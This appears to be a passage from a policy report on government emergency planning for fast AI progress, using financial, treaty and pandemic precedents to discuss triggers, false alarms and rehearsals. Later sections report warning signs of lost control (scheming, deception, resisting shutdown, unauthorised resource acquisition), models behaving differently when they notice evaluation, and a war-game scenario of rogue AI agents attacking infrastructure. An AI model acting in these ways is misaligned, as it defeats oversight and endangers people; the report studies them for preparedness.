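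The options in the memo had no legal authority or money behind them, because each needed a new law and the Treasury saw no chance of getting one. The economy was still growing, and Swagel (2009) later wrote that it was "unimaginable" that Congress would approve such a fund, and even less likely that it would create one and leave it unused until an emergency. Paulson would have to announce that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, write in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that officials also feared that asking Congress and being refused could itself set off the collapse.

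Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. One clause caused an uproar because it would have prevented any court from reviewing the secretary's decisions. The House of Representatives rejected an expanded version by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and American share prices fell almost 9 per cent that day. Congress passed an amended bill on 3 October, with a special inspector general and an oversight panel. Swagel says the three pages were only meant as a starting point, but concedes their brevity was a mistake. Officials had had five months since the memo to draft a fuller bill, including the oversight that legislators were bound to want.

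The law's stated purpose was to buy bad assets, the option the memo favoured. The law also allowed the Treasury to buy stakes in banks, another of the memo's options, because its second definition of a "troubled asset" covered any financial instrument whose purchase the secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, thought necessary for stability. Jester and colleagues had doubted the asset plan from the start and wanted the law to give the Treasury broad authority.

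The Treasury needed that authority within days. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, and the first small auction could not take place until about December. Officials expected to buy $5 billion to $10 billion of assets a month once the auctions were running. They thought they needed to buy at least $200 billion to make a difference, which would have taken 20 to 40 months. Putting capital into banks was faster, and it went further because each dollar could support $8 to $12 of lending.

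Even the capital option wrongly assumed that private investors would put money into banks. Treasury staff had been working on a scheme in which the government would match private investment, but by October hardly any investors were willing. Between 9 and 13 October, staff wrote new terms for the government to invest alone. The heads of the nine largest banks came to the Treasury on 13 October and accepted. The government could not legally force them, so it had made the terms generous. Paulson cancelled the asset purchases on 12 November, and by late January the government had invested $194.2 billion in 317 institutions.

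Some critics suspected that the Treasury had always meant to buy stakes in banks. Swagel denies this, and says a bill to buy stakes would have won no Republican votes in the House. He may be right on both points, but legislators who had voted for one policy still got another, and the programme quickly became unpopular. If ministers want powers broad enough to deal with surprises, they should explain why when they ask for them. The episode also suggests that officials should keep their second choice ready to use. The Treasury spent much of October designing auctions it never held, and had to write the terms for buying stakes over a holiday weekend.

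Alvarez and colleagues argue that emergency powers cost less and work better when they are in place before a crisis. Congress gave the government some new powers after 2008, including one to close down large financial firms in an orderly way, but took others away. For example, the Federal Reserve can no longer rescue a single failing firm, and can make emergency loans only through programmes open to many. A plan that relies on the powers that worked in 2008 could therefore fail at the first step.

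### A workable plan that nobody used

After 2008, regulators required the largest banks to prepare for their own failure. Under a resolution plan, the authorities make a bank's owners and some of its lenders bear the losses, often by turning bonds into shares, while the bank stays open. Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had such a plan in March 2023, when customers were quickly withdrawing their money. The plan would have provided about 73 billion Swiss francs of new capital, and the Swiss authorities had prepared to carry it out on the weekend of 18 and 19 March. Instead they arranged for a rival bank, UBS, to take over Credit Suisse with support from the government and the central bank.

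The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reviewed the case that October in *2023 Bank Failures*. It concluded that the framework was sound because the framework had given the Swiss authorities a plan they could have carried out if they had not preferred the takeover. The review also listed problems to fix. American securities law complicated the conversion of bonds held by US investors. The bank would have needed very large public loans even after the conversion, and the Swiss government had to use emergency law to offer extra lending that weekend. The Board also wanted authorities to prepare more methods, such as selling all or part of a bank, and to study how converting bonds might unsettle markets.

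The Board helped design the international rules for these plans, so it had an interest in finding that they worked. Nobody can check its conclusion, because the authorities never carried out the plan. Even an unused plan can be useful, though, since the authorities could negotiate with UBS knowing that they had an alternative if the talks failed.

The decision probably made such plans less credible. Investors have seen a government with a prepared plan for a large bank choose something else on the day, and they may expect the next government to do the same. A government can limit this damage by writing down in advance which alternatives it would prefer and under what conditions, so that investors see a takeover as part of the plan rather than a failure to follow it.

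### Agreements drafted before a crisis

A national plan for AI would soon run into other countries' laws, because a company may train a system in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a third. In March 2026 Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, proposed that governments draft agreements before a crisis and keep them ready. It set three conditions. First, states should settle the agreement's scope and function, including the main duties, the wording and, in general terms, how to deal with countries that break the rules. Second, the agreement should come in separable parts, so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis and amend them later. Third, the countries carrying it out should be ready to use existing enforcement bodies.

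Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners. It amends the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, though the amendment's main benefit is to slow global warming. The United States had led work on a full draft years before enough governments were willing to agree. Informal talks alongside the official ones let countries try out ideas without committing themselves.

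The amendment meets the three conditions fairly well. All countries accepted the same basic duty to cut these gases, but on different timetables. Rich countries generally began in 2019, most developing countries were to freeze their use in 2024, and a group including India and the Gulf states had until 2028 to do so. The Montreal Protocol already had a system of national reports and a fund to help poorer countries comply.

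Kigali is weaker evidence about emergencies, because no sudden crisis forced governments to sign and about seven years passed between the first proposals and the agreement. The example supports having a draft ready when political opinion changes, but it doesn't show that having one would let governments agree in a week.

Suppose that the invented government drafts an AI agreement with five allies. The fixed core requires each country to tell the others within 24 hours if its tests suggest a sudden leap in AI, to share the results, and to pause new releases on its territory for 14 days. Separate parts deal with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and governments activate only those they need. The draft therefore meets the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet because AI has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol and its decades of reporting. Each country would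 have to rely on its own export controls, courts and regulators. AI would also be harder to inspect than hydrofluorocarbon production, which inspectors can measure, because companies hold most of the information about what their AI systems can do, as Chatham House itself points out.

Chatham House also suggests that states could draft a text now and put off the hardest questions, including enforcement and who bears the costs, until they approve it and bring it into force. That would make drafting easier, but it would leave ministers to argue about those questions during a crisis, when they have the least time. The six invented governments would do better to sign a narrower agreement, perhaps covering only the 24-hour warning and the sharing of test results, and fully settle how it would work.

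Some arrangements don't need a treaty. For example, Chatham House points out that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis procedures to financial shocks caused by AI. Chatham House also wants governments to prepare their own powers, such as demanding data quickly or restricting a system for a limited time, and to let courts check how those powers are used.

### How much to fix in advance

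The officials writing the invented fast-AI plan have to choose between a complete script for one crisis and a set of separate orders that they can combine. They estimate that staff could carry out the script in one day if it matched the crisis, but would need 15 days to rewrite it if it didn't. Staff could put together the separate orders in three days for any of the crises the officials have considered. If the chance of a match is one in two, the script takes eight days on average. It is faster on average than the separate orders only if that chance is above 86 per cent, and few planners could be that confident about an event they have never seen.

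They choose the separate orders, and then go through the plan deciding what to settle now.

| Part of the invented plan | Settled in advance | Decided on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One minister and two named deputies | Whether to act |
| Legal powers | A legal opinion on each order, with doubts marked | Which order to use |
| Money | £30 million that staff can spend without new approval | What to spend it on |
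| Draft texts | Orders and public statements with blanks | The company, the system and the reasons |
| Contacts | Two people at each AI company and hospital group, also listed on paper | Whom else to bring in |
| First day | Call the companies, preserve records, start testing | Which system to test first |
| Places to stop | Every order lapses after 14 days | Whether to renew it or end it early |
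| Failed assumptions | A second method for each important step | When to switch |

The last row takes the most work. The plan assumes, for example, that the company will cooperate when the minister asks it to withdraw a system. If it refuses, staff can serve the order on the data centres that run the system. If those are abroad, the minister has to ask an ally to act, so the plan needs the name of the person to call and a request that the ally's lawyers have already read. If someone has copied the system to computers that nobody can identify, withdrawal will not work. Under the plan, staff then stop trying to shut the system down and start protecting the hospitals, banks and power stations it could attack.

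## Setting the trigger

The hypothetical government now has draft orders, a trained team and money, but nobody has decided what would trigger the plan. If the trigger goes off too late, the preparation is wasted, and if it goes off too often, ministers will learn to ignore it.

### A number, a person or a deadline

The simplest trigger is a measured threshold, a fixed level at which the plan starts. Everyone can see when it is close, and a minister who dislikes the consequences cannot easily delay them. European Union rules use such thresholds to decide which computer failures financial firms must report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption and losses above €100,000. But a threshold covers only what its designers chose to measure, and people who would lose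 out if it were crossed will try to stay just below it.

A government can instead leave the decision to a named person, as the British War Book did by making the foreign secretary responsible for advising when to take precautions. That person can weigh evidence that nobody thought to measure, but may act too late, because anyone about to order something costly on doubtful evidence has good reasons to wait for another week of data.

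A threshold can also force a decision without dictating it. When the threshold is crossed, the minister has to decide whether to act within, say, 48 hours, and record the reasons. International health rules come close to this. A government that finds a single case of smallpox must notify the World Health Organization (WHO), but the notification does not commit anyone to a particular response. A rule like this stops officials from ignoring an unwelcome result and lets them disregard a faulty one, though it won't help if the minister decides to wait every time.

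The invented government uses all three. When a measurement crosses a set threshold, its assessment team automatically starts work, since that takes few resources. If the team finds a worrying result, the minister must decide whether to pause new releases. Withdrawing a system that hospitals already use is left to the minister's judgement.

### Signposts and adaptive pathways

Assumption-based planning, the RAND method, helps officials choose what to watch. They list a plan's assumptions, pick out the important ones that could fail within the plan's lifetime, and find a signpost for each that would show it was failing. They also look for shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. The fast-AI plan is a hedging action in case the official forecast of steady progress is wrong. That forecast assumes people will keep doing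 most AI research, so one signpost might be the share of experiments at AI companies that AI systems design and run by themselves. Someone has to be responsible for reporting that share, and companies have to supply the figures.

Planners using adaptive pathways set out a sequence of possible responses, estimate the conditions in which each would stop working, and work back to the point at which they must choose the next one. The Environment Agency's plan for the Thames estuary, first published in 2012, is a well-known example. London will eventually have to improve or replace the Thames Barrier, its movable flood gates, but the date depends on how fast the sea rises. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the flood walls, and can bring decisions forward without starting a new plan.

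Planners for sea level rise have decades of warning, and scientists agree on how to measure the rise, but planners for fast AI progress have less notice and less reliable signals.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a sudden leap in AI has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, and the government has a warning signal that detects 90 per cent of leaps but gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of years without one. In 1,000 years there would be 10 leaps, and the signal would detect 9 of them. It would also give about 50 false alarms in the other 990 years. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alarms, about 15 per cent, would be real.

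On the officials' earlier figures, the plan averts £5 billion of damage if the leap is real and costs £1 billion if it is not. Carrying out the whole plan after one alarm would therefore gain an average of £0.77 billion from real leaps and lose an average of £0.85 billion on false alarms, so the officials would do slightly better to ignore the alarm.

A second test changes the result. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the real cases that reach it and wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the false alarms. Now 45 per cent of confirmed alarms are real, and acting on one has an average benefit of £2.25 billion and an average cost of £0.55 billion. False activations fall from about 5 per cent a year to 1 per cent, the rate the officials assumed in their budget, but the government catches 81 per cent of leaps instead of 90. The two tests must fail for different reasons, because tests built on the same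 flawed data will tend to be wrong together.

This is a further reason to make the first stage cheap and easy to reverse. If each alarm leads only to £1 million of extra testing, false alarms cost about £50,000 a year. If each one leads straight to withdrawing AI systems, false alarms cost about £50 million a year, more than twice the plan's whole budget.

### How early to set it

Checking an alarm takes time, and so does everything that follows. Suppose that danger begins when some measure of AI reaches a level *D*, that the measure doubles every *d* months, and that the plan needs *T* months to be ready. The measure will double *T*/*d* times while officials prepare, so they have to set the trigger at

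*D* ÷ 2^(*T*/*d*)

METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for its time horizon is 3.6 months. At that rate, a plan that needs 12 months would have to be triggered at about a tenth of *D*. With a doubling time of seven months, the trigger would be about a third of *D*. Officials who set the trigger assuming seven months would have only about six months to prepare if the true figure was 3.6.

Shortening the preparations allows a much higher trigger. At the faster pace, the 18 months needed for standby arrangements would put the trigger at one thirty-second of *D*, and few ministers would act on a reading so far below the danger level. The officials' early work cuts the wait to three months, so the trigger can rise to more than half of *D*. Delays in measurement lower the trigger. If the team tests AI systems every three months and needs another month to report, a 12-month plan needs 16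 months, and its trigger falls from a tenth of *D* to less than a twentieth.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but companies release AI models one at a time. If *D* is 1,000 and the trigger is 100, a model that scores 99 does not reach the trigger. If the next one scores 300, only about six months remain. The officials can allow for a jump of that size by dividing the trigger by three, but this would cause more false alarms.

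A poor measure is harder to correct for. Tests become less useful as models learn to pass them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) judged that METR's measure was close to its limit in May, because the leading models could complete all but a few of its tasks. METR has since added harder ones. Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. Models in that research acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated.

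Nobody has measured *D* itself. With a 3.6-month doubling time, two advisers whose estimates of *D* differ by a factor of ten will disagree by a year about when to start.

### Making a vaccine and giving it

In 1976, American health officials also had to act early on very little evidence. That January, an influenza virus normally found in pigs infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One soldier died, 13 others fell ill, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught the virus. It resembled the one that had killed about half a million Americans in 1918. By March, however, nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else.

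The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, found that most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 per cent but did not compare figures. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point officials would store the vaccine instead of using it, but got no answer. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, then wrote a memo that combined making the vaccine, planning the campaign and vaccinating the whole population in one decision, due within two weeks. The vaccine makers needed an answer by then because they had to order the eggs in which they grew the virus, but the decision to vaccinate people could have waited. President Gerald Ford announced the full programme that month.

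Vaccination began on 1 October, but the pandemic never came. The government suspended vaccination on 16 December to investigate cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis, among vaccinated people.

In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have separated the two decisions. He could have ordered the vaccine in March and made mass vaccination depend on a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also wanted officials to state their assumptions publicly and decide in advance "what evidence on which things, when and why" would change the plan. Ford had mentioned no conditions in March. When he reviewed the programme that summer, his advisers could still tell him that a pandemic was possible, and he had no previously stated condition for stopping.

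Sencer's staff had a serious argument for not waiting. The vaccine took two weeks to work, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country in days. Sceptics of the programme later said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if vaccine had been in store. If cases doubled every four days, 10 cases would become about 3.7 million in two months and two weeks. That is less than 2 per cent of the population, so the vaccine would still have reached most people in time. But 500 cases, the size of the Fort Dix outbreak, would have become 185 million. Real epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect, but the trigger would still have had to be a very small number of cases, and doctors would have had to spot them quickly.

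Waiting would have saved little money, since the vaccine itself accounted for $100 million of the memo's $134 million estimate. But it would have avoided the side effects and much of the damage to the government's reputation.

### A trigger borrowed from someone else

In 2009 a new swine flu virus spread around the world. The WHO used a scale of six alert phases, and its director-general, Margaret Chan, decided when to move between them after taking expert advice. Fox News' *The WHO's pandemic alert phases* explained that the upper phases marked how far the virus had spread, not how ill it made people. On 11 June Chan declared phase 6, a full pandemic, and described its severity as moderate.

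Several European governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that would take effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. The declaration of phase 6 triggered those contracts, and some governments ended up with millions of doses they did not use. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reports that critics accused the WHO of having removed severity from its guidelines that April, which the WHO denied. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story, an Australian magazine, rejected the idea of a drug-company conspiracy and blamed the WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans".

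Governments had good reason to act on spread alone, because vaccine takes months to make and nobody knows in the first weeks how deadly a new virus will be. If manufacturers had waited for reliable figures, the vaccine could have arrived after the worst was over. But governments did not have to fix the size of their orders then. A contract can reserve a factory when a virus spreads and let the buyer reduce the order once its severity is clear. Britain's vaccine contract with Baxter had a break clause, but its contract with GlaxoSmithKline did not.

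The governments had also tied their spending to a scale that the WHO used to report how far a virus had spread. Fineberg, who had co-written the study of 1976, chaired the committee that reviewed the WHO's response. The committee recommended simpler phases and a separate measure of severity.

### Criteria for AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event would qualify immediately, before anyone had confirmed harm: an AI system helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over its system. Other criteria cover near misses and the harm's severity, reversibility and spread across borders. The team tested the criteria on ten cases, most of them real incidents. Five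 warranted escalation, two warranted an alert, and three warranted neither.

The exercise also revealed weaknesses in existing laws. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may notice the theft at once but never learn what the thieves did with them. Laws also tend to judge incidents one at a time. In one case, the image generator Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour at its peak. A single image might rate as moderate harm, so a law that assesses each image separately would miss the case.

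Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A fixed threshold would either always be exceeded or never be reached. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses. That requires a reliable baseline, and companies hold most of the data needed to set one.

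The test was small, and the researchers were testing their own criteria. Troublingly, the criteria excluded an alleged plot to make the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Early evidence will often be that incomplete, so the invented government would do better to keep such cases under review than to discard them.

### Differences between companies

AI companies try to act before an incident through if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific protective step if an AI system shows a specific dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. A trigger therefore also needs a rule for inconclusive tests.

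Anterola and colleagues compared the policies of three leading companies as they stood in April 2026.

| Company | Threshold for cyberattacks | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Progress at twice the expected rate, plausibly because of AI |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm | AI progress speeds up substantially |
| OpenAI (cyber: "High" level) | Can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important flaws | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

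OpenAI bases its cyber threshold on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its threshold on the harm that would follow, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on what it is compared with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that companies often compare a new model with earlier AI instead of with a world without AI. Each model then looks only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if the total risk has risen a lot.

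Even a precise threshold can be hard to apply. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people write a biological protocol, one model improved results by a measured factor of 1.82 and a later one by 1.97, just under the preset threshold of 2. Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported no margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance.

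For automated research, Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They applied it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The model scored 161 on a combined index of AI tests, compared with 145 for a model released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16. This is well below the threshold, although the earlier trend came from only two older models.

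Such a trigger is late by design, since AI would make as much progress during the three months as it would have made in 15 months at the old rate. The baseline also matters. The invented plan fails if AI advances at more than about three and a quarter times today's pace, so a trigger set at five times today's pace would go off too late. A trigger set at five times the older trend might be early enough. If AI is already advancing at 2.7 times that trend, the trigger would go off at about 1.9 times today's pace. Officials need to write a fixed baseline into the plan, because one that they keep updating could hide a steady acceleration.

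### Warning signs of lost control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at an American think tank propose seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system: scheming, manipulation, deception, resistance to being shut down or changed, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Their warning scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 there are no signs anywhere, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, level 3 consistent patterns across several incidents, and level 4 widespread incidents with measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed and harm is widespread.

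They acknowledge that by level 4 such systems may already be widely used, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it, so a plan that needs months of preparation would have to start at level 2 or 3. The levels also overlap. Two indicators in the same system can be enough for level 3, yet signs seen only in research belong to level 1. An experiment in which a model both schemes and tries to avoid replacement, like one that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, could fit either level. The scale is useful as a set of signposts, but before using it as a trigger, a government would have to remove that ambiguity and attach an action to each level.

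### When several countries have to agree

Governments that want to act together on a threshold face a further difficulty, which economists have studied in experiments about climate change. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that players who know exactly where catastrophe begins nearly always cooperate to avoid it, but that cooperation collapses when they are unsure. Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the amount of uncertainty in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

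*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a game in which groups of ten players bought chips for a common pool. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every player lost €15. A group could buy only 100 chips at the lower price, so reaching 150 meant buying some at €1.

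| Where the threshold might be | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | About €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | About €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | About €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | About €0.20 | 0% |

The middle column follows from the rules. If the threshold might be anywhere between 140 and 160, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by about 5 percentage points, which is worth €0.75. The chip also pays €0.05, for a total gain of €0.80, so a selfish player will not spend €1 on it. Cooperation failed in every group where a chip returned less to the player than it cost.

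Later evidence is a little more hopeful. Hurlstone and colleagues gave groups a warning halfway through a longer game. Cooperation improved, though not reliably, when the warning narrowed the range of possible thresholds to within 10 per cent of the expected value. Narrowing it to within 30 per cent did not help. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes a separate experiment in which groups did especially badly when they did not know even the probabilities of the possible thresholds, as is the case for governments with AI.

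These were games for small sums, and governments can punish and reward one another in ways the players could not. Still, estimates of where AI becomes dangerous differ by much more than 10 per cent. The invented government and its five allies therefore stop trying to agree on the danger level and instead negotiate a trigger for the 24-hour warning in their draft agreement. The trigger is a fixed score on a named test, so it is certain even though the danger level is not. But missing the threshold in the experiments automatically cost every player money, while a country that ignores an agreed score faces no automatic penalty. The allies therefore agree that a country that fails to report will lose access to the others' test results.

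## Rehearsing the plan and acting on the results

The invented government now has draft orders, a trigger and an agreement with five allies, but nobody has tried to use any of them. A rehearsal can show that a telephone number is wrong, or that two departments both think they are in charge. The plan improves only if someone then fixes these faults, and governments have been better at holding exercises than at fixing what they find.

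### From discussion to deployment

Exercises differ mainly in how much of the work people actually do. The table lists the usual kinds, from cheapest to most expensive, with faults that each might reveal in the invented fast-AI plan.

| Kind of exercise | What people do | A fault it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their decisions in one room | Two ministers each expect the other to sign the order |
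| Drill | Carry out a single task for real | The lawyer on night duty cannot open the draft orders |
| Command post exercise | Work from their own offices by telephone and email while organisers send them invented news | Every request for test results waits for the same official |
| Full deployment | Move staff and equipment | A hospital's substitute system fails under a normal day's work |

An official in a tabletop exercise can complete a task by saying "we would call the company", while a command post exercise requires someone to find the number and get an answer. The tabletop exercise should still come first, because there is no point in deploying hundreds of people to test a plan that lacks a legal basis.

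Drills can reveal whether staff follow a plan in practice. *Patient-zero Drill Put Health Facilities to the Test* (LampLighter, 2026), a summary of an Ars Technica article, describes a drill in which actors with make-up and fake symptoms walked into 73 American health facilities. About 40 per cent of the facilities failed. Staff who can describe the correct procedure may still miss an infectious patient when they are busy.

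### Cygnus and Pegasus

Exercise Cygnus, Britain's pandemic rehearsal of October 2016, was a command post exercise. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), more than 950 people took part over three days, from 13 government departments, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums. In these forums, an area's councils, emergency services and health bodies plan together. The participants faced an invented influenza that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

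The organisers judged the command structure sound but found the country's plans, policies and capability "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. The national strategy dated from 2011 and came with at least eight other documents. Some of the plans and organisations it mentioned no longer existed. Some bodies had nothing in writing and relied on what departing staff remembered of the 2009 swine flu. Participants also had no evidence of how the public would react to their decisions about mass burials and about which patients the health service would treat.

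Covid-19 tested these findings a little over three years later, and the next national rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, came in autumn 2025. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a ministerial statement, calls it the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Every government department took part. The exercise simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus, from a family of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis. Participants responded to its emergence on 18 September, worked on containing it on 9 October and worked on limiting its harm on 30 October. A minister said in the House of Lords' *Exercise Pegasus 2025* debate that each phase involved 6,000 professionals.

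The UK government promised a full report by winter 2026, but it included some early findings in its pandemic strategy in March 2026 (UK government, 2026). These findings can be used to track three of the four main lessons of Cygnus.

| Lesson from Cygnus | Later action | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Write one document explaining who does what | The Cabinet Office wrote a new one for central government in 2025 | Pegasus found that decision-making roles still needed to be clearer, particularly for local bodies |
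| Prepare emergency laws | Officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill | Ministers used it as a starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, but it lacked some powers they needed |
| Find out how the public would react | The organisers of Pegasus held 16 focus groups and four surveys | The full report was still to come |

The draft bill is the best evidence that Cygnus did some good. The exercise reportedly prompted ministers to have emergency legislation drafted (PoliticsHome, *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*). The draft saved time in 2020 even though the disease was not influenza. The health department is now preparing a replacement, due by March 2027, from which ministers could choose the powers that suit a particular disease. The first row is less encouraging because, nine years after Cygnus, officials were still working out who decides what.

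People who took part in Pegasus disagree about how good it was. A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, collected their views for *COVID-19 Inquiry Module 1*. Public Health Wales, the country's public health agency, called the exercise a "game changer" because it covered social measures and choices across government. The agency has since revised its emergency plan, partly in response to the exercise, according to its *PHW EPRR Annual Report* (2026). A group representing bereaved families thought the exercise concentrated too much on health and did not properly weigh the downsides of lockdowns and school closures. A fire service said it left out a second emergency, such as a flood, during the pandemic. The full report may settle some of these disagreements, but witnesses also told the committee that the exercise's criteria for success were unclear, which would make any verdict hard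 to check.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed an influenza pandemic in four stages in 2019. The City of Chicago (2019) lists a tabletop exercise for the department's own staff in January, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, a seminar for federal agencies and states in May, and a four-day functional exercise, similar to a command post exercise, in August. In the scenario, a strain of bird flu that had begun to spread between people made 110 million Americans ill, put 7.7 million in hospital and killed 586,000.

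During the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise, federal agencies competed over who was in charge, and states and hospitals struggled to find out what equipment was stockpiled, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. The draft of HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020) gives some of the reasons. Two federal plans did not describe how the government would organise itself when HHS was the lead agency. The government had not set aside enough money for a severe pandemic, and it was unclear whether states could redirect the federal grants they already had.

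HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19. In March the White House moved leadership of the response from HHS to the federal disaster agency, so the question of who was in charge came up again during the real emergency. The organisers had found the right faults, but the country had only five months to correct them, and some corrections needed money from Congress.

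### Rehearsing a bank failure

British financial authorities had more time to fix a known weakness and still did not. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised banks, rehearsed banking crises together in the years before 2007. By 2004 they knew they lacked good ways to handle a failing bank. Britain had no special insolvency law for banks, so closing one could have frozen its customers' accounts. Deposit insurance covered all of a saver's first £2,000 but only 90 per cent of the next £33,000, so someone with £35,000 in a failed bank could lose £3,300 and might wait months for the rest.

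In September 2007 news broke that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on borrowing from financial markets, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Savers queued outside its branches the next morning, which was sensible given the deposit insurance rules. The queues ended only after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee the bank's deposits. Parliament passed an emergency law to nationalise the bank in February 2008 and created a permanent system for dealing with failing banks a year later.

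The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, later found that the three authorities had not prioritised the earlier work because they saw no immediate prospect of a large bank failing. The rehearsals could not change that expectation. Any remedy also needed new legislation, which the three authorities shared responsibility for proposing. Officials had identified the fault correctly, but they continued to base policy on the official forecast, so the repair never seemed urgent.

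### Rehearsing AI crises

The best-documented AI exercises are those in RAND's Day After AGI series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person, though definitions differ. In each exercise, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players have two hours and do not prepare beforehand.

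*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. It begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

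| Participants in Robot Insurgency | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that might require moving forces towards Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so players in every run wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres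 that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications.

Every group wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could. Private companies own most such systems, and many come from abroad. The players did not know which ones were most vulnerable or what else would stop working if they were switched off. In one run, players realised that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone networks they needed to coordinate the response. The invented government has the same problem, because its contact list is on paper but it still needs telephones to reach the people on it.

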